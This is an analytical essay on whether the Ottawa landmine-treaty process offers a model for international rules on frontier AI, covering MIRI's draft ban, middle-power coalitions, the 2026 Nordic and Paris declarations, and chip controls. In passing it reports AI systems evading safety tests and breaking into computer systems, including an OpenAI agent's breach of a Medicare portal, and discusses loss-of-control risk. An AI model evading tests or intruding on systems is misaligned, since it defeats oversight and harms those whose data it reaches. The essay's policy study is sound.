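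Heavy penalties would make the agreement harder to leave but also riskier to join, because a government that signs has to consider that its next election may bring in opponents of the treaty. Leicht similarly objects that the plan has "no off-ramps" and offers large rewards to any middle power that breaks ranks. Leicht calls it an "outright impossible sell" to governments with such different politics, and thinks that campaigning for it would damage the AI safety movement's standing in both middle powers and the United States.

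The author's best answer was that the plan needs governments that are deeply convinced of the danger. A country that expects the winner of the race to dismantle it is hard to bribe. Leicht partly agrees, and warns that middle powers with a large role in chip supply might try to halt AI development if the next few years go badly enough for them. Leicht thinks using that leverage would be "economically suicidal", but that they might feel they had no other choice. That would be a desperate reaction by a few countries, whereas the plan needs many countries to form an orderly coalition before things go that badly.

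*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes that governments deter defection by publicly agreeing that anyone who gains an advantage by cheating should lose more than they gained. The agreement would also include instructions for any future superintelligence on how to remedy the cheating that created it. This needs no new institution, but it deters only a government that expects its own AI to enforce the agreement against it.

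### A draft that starts with the United States and China

MIRI published its draft agreement in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The paper assumes that AI companies are not on course to learn how to control a superintelligence before they build one. It therefore proposes that governments stop them from building one until researchers know how to control it, which could take decades.

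The two superpowers come first because neither can safely stop alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, developers in a third country might catch up in a couple of years. Together, the two could bring in almost everyone else by offering security and access to AI computing and by sanctioning countries that refused.

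Cost is another reason MIRI wants the biggest economies to do the groundwork. It expects monitoring to be most expensive at the start, when there are many non-members to watch and few members to share the work. The burden would be heaviest for small countries, which have smaller economies and weaker intelligence services. The middle-power plan would instead leave the groundwork to countries with fewer resources.

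The draft limits the computation used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations. It also requires members to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. The last column of the table shows how long 16 H100s running at full capacity would take to reach each limit. Real training runs would take roughly twice as long.

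| Limit | Operations | Rule above the limit | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any training | 10^22 | Needs approval and monitoring | About a week |
| Further training of an existing model | 10^23 | Banned | About ten weeks |
| Any training | 10^24 | Banned | About two years |

The cluster limit therefore serves its main purpose, because a banned run on unmonitored chips would take years. It is much less effective at preventing secret smaller runs that should have been reported.

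The ban would cover far more than the newest frontier models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the limit. Companies could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals, one of which set its absolute ban 25 times higher. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties above 10^25 operations but does not ban models for exceeding that threshold.

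The limit is low because training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run at the 10^24 limit would match today's 10^25 run in a little over two years. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and, in an emergency, lets the head of its technical body immediately lower the limits for 30 days. The research restrictions are probably the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors can track chips much more easily than research.

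### Two governments with a veto

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The Council could add members, but every decision to act would need consensus. Each Council member could also veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries could suggest amendments, but only the Council could adopt them.

Article IV, one of the articles that the middle-power plan proposes to borrow, gives the two superpowers direct control over other countries' AI. If a French company wanted to train a model using more than 10^22 operations, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve it in writing, on site. A coalition without the superpowers would have to rewrite this rule.

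The consensus rule also weakens inspections where they matter most. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs the agreement of the whole Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centre. The Mine Ban Treaty, by contrast, lets members send a fact-finding mission by majority vote. MIRI's draft partly makes up for this weakness by having both superpowers run their own intelligence operations against cheating, but these are a poor substitute for on-site inspections.

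Members could also act against a suspected violator without the Council's permission, with cyberattacks or military strikes as a last resort, and the Council would review the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in 2025. In both cases stronger states attacked a country without nuclear weapons, so these are reasonable precedents for how the two superpowers might treat a smaller country, but they are of little use for judging how anyone would stop the United States or China.

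Leaving would require a year's notice. During that year, the departing country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it could still face military action later if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that this would be difficult to enforce, noting that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest that the two superpowers could install shutdown switches in each other's clusters. Without these or something similar, it is hard to see what would make the United States give up its chips if it left.

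The draft also makes the large assumption that both governments will want it. Scher and colleagues say that the political will did not exist in 2025. They outline a sequence that starts with a joint declaration and secure communication channels, then adds advance notice of large training runs, and only later sets binding limits. MIRI argues that political will can appear suddenly, for example after a crisis.

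There is a theoretical case that the superpowers could agree. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the beliefs that might lead the United States to race are also reasons not to. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival has a strong reason to attack before the race ends, and a state that cares about survival should also fear losing control of the AI. Miotti (2026), who founded and runs ControlAI, argues more simply in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building something that could wipe out humanity.

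The agreement's prospects depend heavily on whether leaders think they could control a superintelligence. If they don't, cheating gains them nothing, and they mainly need proof that the other side has stopped too. If they do, cheating might win them everything, as Manheim points out, and they would have to trust inspections that they could themselves refuse. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) reports that Washington wants a two-year lead before it talks to Beijing, although past arms control succeeded only between equals. If China is only months behind, the United States could take a long time to gain that lead, and China would have little reason to sign an agreement that made the gap permanent.

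### How each plan departs from the Ottawa Process

Under the middle-power plan, governments that share an aim begin without the great powers, and no outsider can veto the text. The same step made the Ottawa Process possible. But Canada and its partners relied on example and stigma, and never tried to punish the United States for keeping its mines. That was enough because the mine ban helped its members even if other countries stayed out. A ban on superintelligence works only if the superpowers obey it, so the plan adds coercion.

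Coercion makes it much harder to recruit members. The American allies that defied the United States over mines would not give up its protection to join the nuclear ban. The middle-power plan calls for such countries to go further, by imposing sanctions on their protector and claiming a right to attack its data centres. They could sign at first without doing either, but they would know they might have to later.

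Unlike the Ottawa Process, in which states chose whether to join, MIRI's draft requires two particular governments to take part from the start. Either could weaken the text or refuse to negotiate, as any state could under the consensus rule that Axworthy escaped in 1996. Scher and colleagues accept this because most frontier development takes place in those two countries. They are probably right that a ban on superintelligence needs both in the end, but that does not mean both must join first.

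Middle powers could carry out only the easiest part of the coalition plan. They could sign a conditional agreement, develop inspection methods and offer the superpowers a finished text, without using embargoes or force. This would put much less pressure on the United States and China, but more governments might join, and the text would be ready if a crisis changed either superpower's position. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning. If superintelligence is as close as that implies, a conditional agreement might be too slow, but a coalition strong enough to coerce the United States would take even longer to build.

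## What Canada and other middle powers did about frontier AI in 2026

Governments did much less in 2026 than either of the researchers' plans would require. Some leaders signed two joint statements on frontier AI, one in September and one in November. Canada signed both statements but didn't initiate them, and neither one calls for a binding treaty.

### Carney's coalitions and a closed meeting in Ottawa

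Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, had begun the year with a speech that seemed to promise more. In *Davos 2026* (Carney, 2026), his January address to the World Economic Forum, he spoke of the end of the rules-based international order and praised the strengths of the middle powers. As quoted by the G7 Research Group, he called Canada's new approach "variable geometry", meaning different coalitions for different issues. His example was the Coalition of the Willing, the countries supporting Ukraine's defence. In a longer extract in The Daily Star's *'A world of fortresses will be poorer, more fragile'*, he describes coalitions built "issue by issue, with partners who share enough common ground to act together".

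This is close to the idea behind self-selected membership, since the partners choose each other based on their goals and outsiders get no veto. But such a coalition can just as well send weapons or sign trade deals as write a treaty.

Canada published a national AI strategy in June. That month, AI policy advisers met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the second International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio oversaw. A reporter attended on condition of attributing remarks only to Bengio. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, speakers wanted middle powers, perhaps led by Canada, to create an authority over AI companies that would be separate from the United States and China.

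One adviser said that little of substance had followed the Davos speech. The adviser thought "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development, because Canada did not have "the right chips". The adviser presumably meant bargaining chips, and wanted a middle-power coalition to get some.

The adviser was probably right about a pause. A pause by Canada and its likely partners would stop very little AI development, because the leading developers are elsewhere. Axworthy's challenge did not make the United States give up its mines either, but many of the governments that accepted it had mines to destroy.

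Another participant, who had recently been to California, reported that people building frontier models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI hoped for help from middle powers and did not trust the American government to act in good faith. This second-hand, anonymous account is weak evidence of what the companies' staff think. At the G7 summit in France that week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead called for a coalition led by the United States, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one.

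That is a long way from Axworthy, who set a deadline just after the Americans had declined to accept one.

### Norway and Finland's September call

The first joint statement came from Norway and Finland on 21 September. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) mentions AI systems that had recently got around safety tests and broken into real computer systems. It asks for three things:

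- Companies should adopt transparent safety procedures, including mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to the necessary expertise.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI passes agreed levels of capability.

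The third request is the most ambitious, and an institution with those powers might well need a treaty. But the signatories asked only to explore it, without setting a date or attaching a draft.

The Finnish list has leaders or ministers from 20 countries, plus the president of the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Australia, Spain, Kenya, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and five of the ten states that steered the Ottawa Process: Canada, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway and South Africa. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. Another country may have signed late, or Stanciuc may have counted Finland twice because both its president and prime minister signed. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by then.

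When a Norwegian radio host asked what a call like this changes, Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, more or less conceded that it might not change much. But he said Norway had little choice except to use every diplomatic tool it had, because a few companies in a few countries controlled the frontier of research (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*).

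The two initiators differed somewhat on speed. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that development of the most advanced models must go at a pace that keeps people in control. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said that countries could compete, cooperate or slow development down, and that he preferred to cooperate. Supporters of the mine ban disagreed about definitions and deadlines, but they had agreed to seek a ban before they started drafting.

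### The Paris call of 9 November

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the second statement, the Paris call for AI safety and security. About 50 people took part, in Paris or by video, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also took part, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

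The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. According to the Canadian page, the declaration was still open and officials were updating it, which probably explains the three additions.

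Nine companies are on both lists: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is on Canada's list but not the Dutch one. Canada's list also includes four research and advocacy groups, among them Bengio's organisation, LawZero.

Even the wording was not quite settled. Both versions describe transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent, but the Dutch version adds verification.

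The commitments come under three headings. Under the first, governments, researchers and developers promise to build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would focus on misuse, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and on people losing control of an AI. They also agree to publish their non-sensitive test results in a standard format and add them to a shared public collection.

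Most of the companies' promises come under the second heading, responsibility. They promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will support testing by qualified outsiders, but only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which seems to let a company carry on as before. They also promise to create ways to shut a model down, "including during training and internal use".

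The shutdown promise is probably the most useful part of the declaration, because it also covers models that a company never offers abroad, which middle powers' own laws would miss. But the declaration does not specify what should trigger a shutdown, so the company decides.

Governments promise less under this heading. They recognise that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, partly to give AI companies "legal certainty for their economic development".

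Under the third heading, the signatories will share information about serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI, and will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The governments' firmest promise is to give whistleblowers secure, confidential channels for raising concerns.

None of this is legally binding. The declaration, which the Dutch government classifies as a diplomatic statement, has no ratification procedure, inspections, penalties or deadlines. Its toughest phrase commits signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but national authorities set or recognise those standards, so the strictness of the commitment depends on each country's own rules.

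CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacked teeth, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, writes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments, or how well they can work without the United States and China. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* carried the harsher comment that anyone wondering how well the industry's voluntary standards work should "go talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge", the British Columbia town where a shooter killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months earlier without telling the police.

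### Companies among the signatories

No mine manufacturer helped to lead the Ottawa Process. In Paris, the companies whose products were under discussion signed beside the governments.

Including the companies makes sense because the models are on their computers. An outside tester needs their permission or a law that compels them, and only they can shut a model down during training. Anthropic and OpenAI are also two of the three companies that make the strongest models. The governments in Paris got American developers to sign promises that the American government had refused to join. A treaty among middle powers could not have done that, because it would bind only the states that ratified it.

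Because the commitments are voluntary, they have to be ones the companies will accept. In Oslo in 1997, supporters of the mine ban had enough votes to reject any exceptions that other governments proposed. Nobody in Paris could outvote OpenAI, which could have declined to sign. The phrase about "existing practices" looks like the result of that kind of bargaining, although there is no public record of who asked for it. Companies can also drop a voluntary promise whenever it becomes inconvenient. Google, the third leading developer, did not sign the Paris call.

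Companies could usefully give evidence and technical advice on an AI treaty without helping to write it. The ICRC consulted military officers about mines, and their views carried weight, but armies did not get to approve the Mine Ban Treaty.

### Carney, Xi and Trump in Shenzhen

Eight days after the Paris meeting, Carney met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen, where leaders were gathering for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. *Xi and Carney call for deeper ties as Canada looks beyond US* (Castillo, 2026) covered the meeting mainly as a trade story. In January the two countries had agreed that Canada would cut its tariff on up to 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year from 100 per cent to 6.1 per cent, in return for lower Chinese tariffs on Canadian farm products.

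Carney and Xi Jinping also discussed AI. According to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026), the Canadian government's summary of the meeting said that both leaders supported safe and responsible development and would cooperate more on global AI governance. The summary didn't include a timetable or name a body to do this. The next day, Carney told the summit that the lack of global governance was "an enormous risk" and that it was "past time" to develop some. He suggested starting with ways to monitor AI and to share lessons from incidents.

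On 19 November Donald Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already said in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Xi asked the United States and China to coordinate to keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that, according to China's account, Trump called for cooperation on superintelligence, but the article describes no specific safety measure that the two agreed on.

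China, which did not take part in the Ottawa Process, now sounds more open to international rules than the United States. But it signed neither of the year's two statements and has not had to give anything up for this position so far, so it is hard to know how much it would accept.

Canada also has more to lose by annoying Washington than it did in 1996. The day before he met Xi, Carney warned that Canada might turn to Chinese carmakers if trade talks with Trump failed to keep the North American car industry together. A Canadian challenge on AI would come during those talks.

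### A lead state, a core group, a text and a date

By the end of 1996, supporters of a mine ban had a government leading the effort, a small group sharing the work, an Austrian draft treaty and a date for the signing. Supporters of rules on frontier AI had partly secured a lead government and a small group to share the work by the end of November 2026, but had made little visible progress on a draft or a signing date.

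| | Landmines, end of 1996 | The two AI statements of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead state | Canada | Norway and Finland in September, France in November |
| Core group | Ten states, by the usual list | None declared, but Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both |
| Governments behind the aim | About 50, for a total ban | About two dozen, for one statement or the other |
| Draft treaty | Austria's first draft | None |
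| Deadline | Signing in Ottawa by the end of 1997 | None |

Norway looks like the most natural leader. It hosted the final talks on mines, launched the ban on cluster munitions and helped start the September call. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that Norway will also make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027. But that is a regional role among digital ministers, and Norway has not offered to host treaty talks as part of it.

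Britain is more ambitious. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. EconoTimes describes the aim as shared principles and standards, which need not be binding, although a global agreement sounds closer to a treaty than either joint statement does. The G20 also works by consensus and includes the United States, so Britain would be negotiating in the kind of forum that Axworthy left.

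Only campaigners set a firm date for an agreement. In September 2025, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. But unlike Axworthy, campaigners cannot invite heads of government to a signing ceremony.

The lack of a draft treaty and a deadline for AI matters less than the lack of an agreed ban to pursue. The mine ban had neither a draft nor a deadline on the morning of Axworthy's speech, and a willing government could supply both for AI within weeks. But the governments Axworthy addressed had just agreed to seek a legally binding ban. The governments that signed the September call have agreed that AI needs more control but have not yet said what they would forbid.

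### The case for building instead of negotiating

Many advisers to middle powers think treaties are the wrong priority. They argue that a country without its own computing power or AI companies has nothing to bargain with, and should spend its money and political attention on getting them.

Uppsala University (2026) describes two bad options for a mid-sized economy. It can adopt foreign frontier AI and depend on whichever state controls it. That state might restrict the service or keep the best capabilities for itself, and it would decide the AI's values. Or the country can limit its use of AI, stay independent and risk falling permanently behind, economically and militarily. The university's memo suggests that such countries instead pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to develop competitive frontier models together.

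In June, the American government briefly suspended two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which can find weaknesses in software. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says this confirmed Europe's worries about relying on American frontier AI and gave Brussels a new reason to seek technological sovereignty. A treaty on safety testing would not have kept those models available in Europe.

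Other advisers, including Leicht and Ball, emphasize adopting AI quickly more than building it. Adoption is cheaper than training a frontier model and could bring benefits sooner. A country whose hospitals and factories use AI well would also have more to gain from good rules and more experience to offer when governments wrote them.

Mistral and Cohere are well behind the leading American companies, which are still improving, so the pooling plan would need enormous sums and several years to catch up. If it did, it would add a competitor to the race that supporters of a superintelligence ban want to stop, and its member governments would have an expensive project to protect from any limits.

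Yet building and negotiating have many of the same supporters. Bengio and CeSIA, which found the Paris call too weak, are among the authors of a blueprint for joint AI development published by the Paris Peace Forum (2025). Signatories to each of the year's two statements asked for independent testing, which needs computers and skilled staff, so some of the spending would help with either aim. Canada is trying both. It signed the two statements and plans to invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere, which Scott calls a Canadian champion and which also signed the Paris call.

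The two aims conflict most over relations with Washington. An American company designs most of the leading chips, and a government waiting for a large order of them has a strong reason not to start treaty talks that the White House has already rejected. Staffing is less of a problem, because the diplomats who would negotiate a treaty are not the people who would build a data centre.

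## Which features of the process could transfer to frontier AI

Campaigners have compared AI with landmines for more than a decade, usually when discussing weapons. They cited the Mine Ban Treaty as a model in 2014, when CCW members first met to discuss autonomous weapons. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015), a comment in the Yale Law Journal, drew instead on the CCW's amended mines protocol of 1996, which had disappointed supporters of a ban, to argue for regulating autonomous weapons rather than banning them. In February 2026 the Thai foreign ministry published a longer comparison, *From Landmines to Algorithms* (Kamnerdrat, 2026), by a master's student at Peking University. On 21 November, as the talks in Geneva ended, Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for taking the issue elsewhere.

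Researchers who design institutions for frontier AI have tended to look to models other than the Ottawa Process. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's climate panel and the physics laboratory CERN among them. Whether the Ottawa Process is also a useful model depends on what an AI treaty is for, because a feature that suits one aim may not suit another.

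| Feature | Rules for AI used on members' territory | Controls on chips and other inputs | Ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the consensus forum | Works | Works if supplier states join | Could start talks but not stop development |
| Fixed deadline and one draft | Works | Works | Probably too slow |
| Self-selected membership with voting | Works | Works for a small group of suppliers | Fails without the superpowers |
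| Partnership with campaigners | Works | Helps a little | Helps, but needs a willing government |
| Humanitarian framing | Works for testing and incident reports | Fits poorly | Weak; lasers are a better model than mines |
| Simple ban with light verification | Light checks are enough | Needs regular checks | Fails |

### Leaving the consensus forum

Canada could take the landmine talks out of the CCW in Geneva because a treaty without the objectors would still get stockpiles destroyed and mined land cleared. No standing body like the CCW is negotiating a treaty on frontier AI, so governments have no forum to leave and could start talks whenever they liked. They would mainly have to avoid holding the talks in a forum that requires consensus, such as the G20, where Britain hopes to broker an agreement in 2027.

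The American government has said that it rejects global governance of AI altogether, so any forum that needs its consent will probably produce very little. Maslen and Herby report an objection to going ahead without such consent from the Brussels conference in 1997, where Australia suggested that the mine ban might turn out to be a "permanent partial solution". A partial solution was well worth having for mines. It would also be worth having for rules on testing, because patients in a French hospital are safer if somebody has examined the hospital's AI, whatever China does. A partial ban on superintelligence would be worth much less, since the countries outside it would be the ones most able to build it.

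Moving negotiations to a different forum does not by itself produce a demanding treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention is the only binding international treaty on AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eight of the 20 had negotiated or signed it, but that doing so gave none of them a duty aimed at general-purpose models. The convention covers AI systems in general, so a government can join without imposing new requirements specifically on frontier developers.

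Governments interested in frontier AI could agree on a forum fairly easily, but they do not yet have a specific demand to take to it. They could settle on a demand for rules on their own territory without the great powers, but for chip controls they would also need the few states that supply the chips. They could also write a ban on superintelligence without the great powers, but the text would not stop anyone from building it.

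### A deadline and one draft

Axworthy's deadline was realistic partly because the drafters had little to invent. Austria could copy from existing treaties, and every defence ministry already knew what a mine was. Governments argued about definitions and time limits, but the central promise did not change between the first draft and the last.

The Ottawa Process took 14 months from challenge to signature and 29 months from challenge to entry into force. If a government issued a challenge on frontier AI in December 2026 and matched that pace, ministers would sign in February 2028 and the treaty would take effect in May 2029. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Ministers would sign one month before OpenAI's target date, but the treaty would not bind anybody until 14 months after that date.

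OpenAI may miss its target, but it said in September that it had met its previous goal, an "automated research intern", so a government would be unwise to plan on a long delay. Scher and colleagues describe the automation of AI research as an accelerating factor that complicates every forecast. If it speeds up progress, AI could change more in the 15 months between signature and entry into force than in the 14 months of negotiation.

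Even the 29 months may be optimistic, because the later bans took longer. If a process began in December 2026 and moved at the pace of the cluster munitions ban, its treaty would enter into force in about September 2030. At the pace of the nuclear ban, counted from the UN committee's vote to negotiate, it would enter into force in early 2031.

Drafters could shorten the wait for entry into force by requiring fewer ratifications. They could also let governments apply the treaty provisionally, as the Mine Ban Treaty did, though only Mauritius and Switzerland had chosen to do so among the 11 states that had ratified by spring 1998. With both changes, willing governments could be applying the rules soon after a signing in February 2028. That would help with rules for members' own markets but would do little about an automated researcher in California.

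A tight deadline could also force governments to settle their rules before anyone knows how to measure what they want to control. Scholefield and colleagues report that nobody yet knows how to write valid, reliable and comprehensive tests of AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute has said such tests cannot certify a system as safe. A treaty that made a passing score the condition for release might therefore give false confidence.

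The drafters could avoid this problem by starting with duties that don't depend on good tests. Members could require companies to give outside testers access, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas for a framework convention that would list its later protocols in advance, with dates for negotiating them. The CCW, which is also a framework convention, shows a risk of this approach, because its members have to agree again on each protocol. A framework on AI would need to let its members adopt protocols by vote.

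A small group of governments could also have one of its members draft the AI treaty, as Austria did for the Mine Ban Treaty. Several research groups have produced AI treaty texts, but Austria was a government that intended to sign its own draft, and it could decide which comments to accept. Having a government in that role would help with any of the three aims. For a superintelligence ban, however, companies may build superintelligence before a treaty on this timetable is finished.

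### Self-selected membership, and what the members would control

The governments that joined the Ottawa Process had tens of millions of mines in their warehouses and many more in their fields, so they could substantially reduce the danger by keeping their own promises. A group of middle powers that wanted to control frontier AI would own very little of it, so its leverage would have to come from the AI customers in its member countries and its place in the chip supply chain.

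The EU already uses access to its customers as leverage over AI companies. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the EU market. It can also fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's August 2026 article *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, raises the possibility that middle powers could make access to their markets conditional.

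A treaty could extend that power by combining its members' markets. A company loses little by refusing to serve one small country, but would be more reluctant to lose 40. Companies would also benefit if members accepted each other's test results, because passing once would let them sell in every member country. Scholefield and colleagues cite research finding that treaties have worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and included enforcement. They also describe a plan by Robert Trager and others in which an international body would certify countries that met its standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

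Market access gives foreign regulators limited power, because they can normally only keep a model out of their own markets. The American government was able to turn off models in every country at once in June 2026, when it made Anthropic suspend its most capable ones. Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, notes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone.

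Control of the chip supply reaches further, because developers need chips even for models they keep secret. If the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan all cooperated, the group could slow the growth of computing power almost anywhere. But it could not affect the chips already installed in American and Chinese data centres, and a country that loses its supplier will try to replace it.

Within a year of the United States tightening its controls on advanced chips, the Chinese company SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone, which the controls were meant to prevent. Amir cites this example and concludes that capability moved instead of disappearing. That is true, but those chips were still well behind the best made in Taiwan, so the controls probably caused some delay. A delay might be enough for a treaty meant to hold back dangerous development until safety research catches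 up, but it would not be enough for a permanent ban.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would use access to chips as an inducement to join. Only members could own or run chips that, if unsupervised, might lead to superintelligence. This is a strong reason to join if the United States is already a member. Without the United States, middle powers would be trying to stop American companies from using chips that those companies had designed.

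The Oslo voting rule would also work differently in a treaty on chips. In 1997, two-thirds of the participants could settle a dispute over the text, and losing any one of them would have done the mine ban little harm. If other members of a chip treaty outvoted the Netherlands on lithography exports, it could leave, and the treaty would lose its main source of influence over the chip supply. The supplier states would therefore have a veto in practice, whatever the rules of procedure allowed. This veto would be less damaging than the one in the CCW because it would belong to governments that had endorsed the treaty's aim. But it does mean that a chip treaty should start with the few suppliers that matter rather than with as many signatures as possible.

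Self-selected membership suits rules for members' own markets very well, but it is a poor fit for a superintelligence ban. The governments most likely to join are the ones with the least to give up, and they could not control training runs in the United States and China, the research ideas behind those runs, or models whose weights anyone can already download.

### Partnership with campaigners

Kamnerdrat credits campaigners for the mine ban with providing evidence that undermined the military case for mines, giving technical help with the treaty text, and putting pressure on governments at home. Handicap International, for instance, stirred up enough anger in France to help move the French government from the Conference on Disarmament to the Ottawa Process.

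Kamnerdrat thinks the campaign against autonomous weapons has done worse on all of these. Its opponents can call the harm speculative, and it has not persuaded any permanent member of the Security Council to consider alternatives to the CCW. It is also divided, because academics and roboticists like to debate while the large advocacy groups want discipline. According to the paper, campaign leaders pressed the academics to drop arguments about arms races and global security, which the leaders thought were less moving than arguments about civilians.

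The point about evidence is persuasive, but the one about division is less so, because the campaign against mines was also very varied. Its members succeeded because they wanted nearly the same treaty. Groups concerned with frontier AI want different treaties: some would ban superintelligence, starting with either the superpowers or all the other countries, while others want testing standards. The weapons campaigners reportedly dropped the arms race from their case, but the AI groups could not, because competition between companies and countries is a large part of the danger they describe.

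Surgeons could count mine amputees without a manufacturer's permission, but finding out what a frontier model can do usually requires the developer's help. Although outsiders can test a released model as ordinary users, more thorough tests may require access to its weights or internal workings. Campaigners would therefore need a law or treaty to gather some of the evidence they want to use in arguing for one.

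Government institutes could partly fill the gap. Scholefield and colleagues list AI safety institutes in Britain, Canada, France, Japan and Singapore, among others. The British and American institutes have jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Such institutes could serve as technical advisers whom officials trust, much as the ICRC did. But because the institutes work for governments, they cannot embarrass those governments.

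Kamnerdrat recommends that Thailand bring roboticists, lawyers and humanitarian groups into a formal working group, because its diplomats lack the technical knowledge to propose specific rules. Few foreign ministries are likely to be much better prepared for frontier AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found no rules specific to general-purpose AI in South Africa, whose ambassador presided over the Oslo conference. South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026.

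This kind of partnership would be most useful for rules on testing, where outside experts have practical experience. Controls on chips depend more on customs officers and manufacturers. Campaigners have already drafted most of a superintelligence ban, but no government has taken up their text as Canada and Austria took up the ICBL's cause.

### Whether AI incidents can do what mine victims did

Mines had victims in dozens of countries, and the cause of their injuries was obvious. The harm from frontier AI so far is much harder to show to delegates at a conference.

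In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's November 2026 article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

An incident with minor direct effects will not move delegates the way a room of amputees did. The delay of about three months is more useful to supporters of a treaty because it is a good argument for a narrow rule. Governments could require any company that sells AI in their markets to report quickly when one of its systems breaks into somebody's computers. People were killed in Tumbler Ridge, and the complaint against OpenAI there also concerned a failure to inform the authorities. Both cases support a duty to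 report, but they don't show that more capable AI would escape human control, which is the main reason for banning superintelligence.

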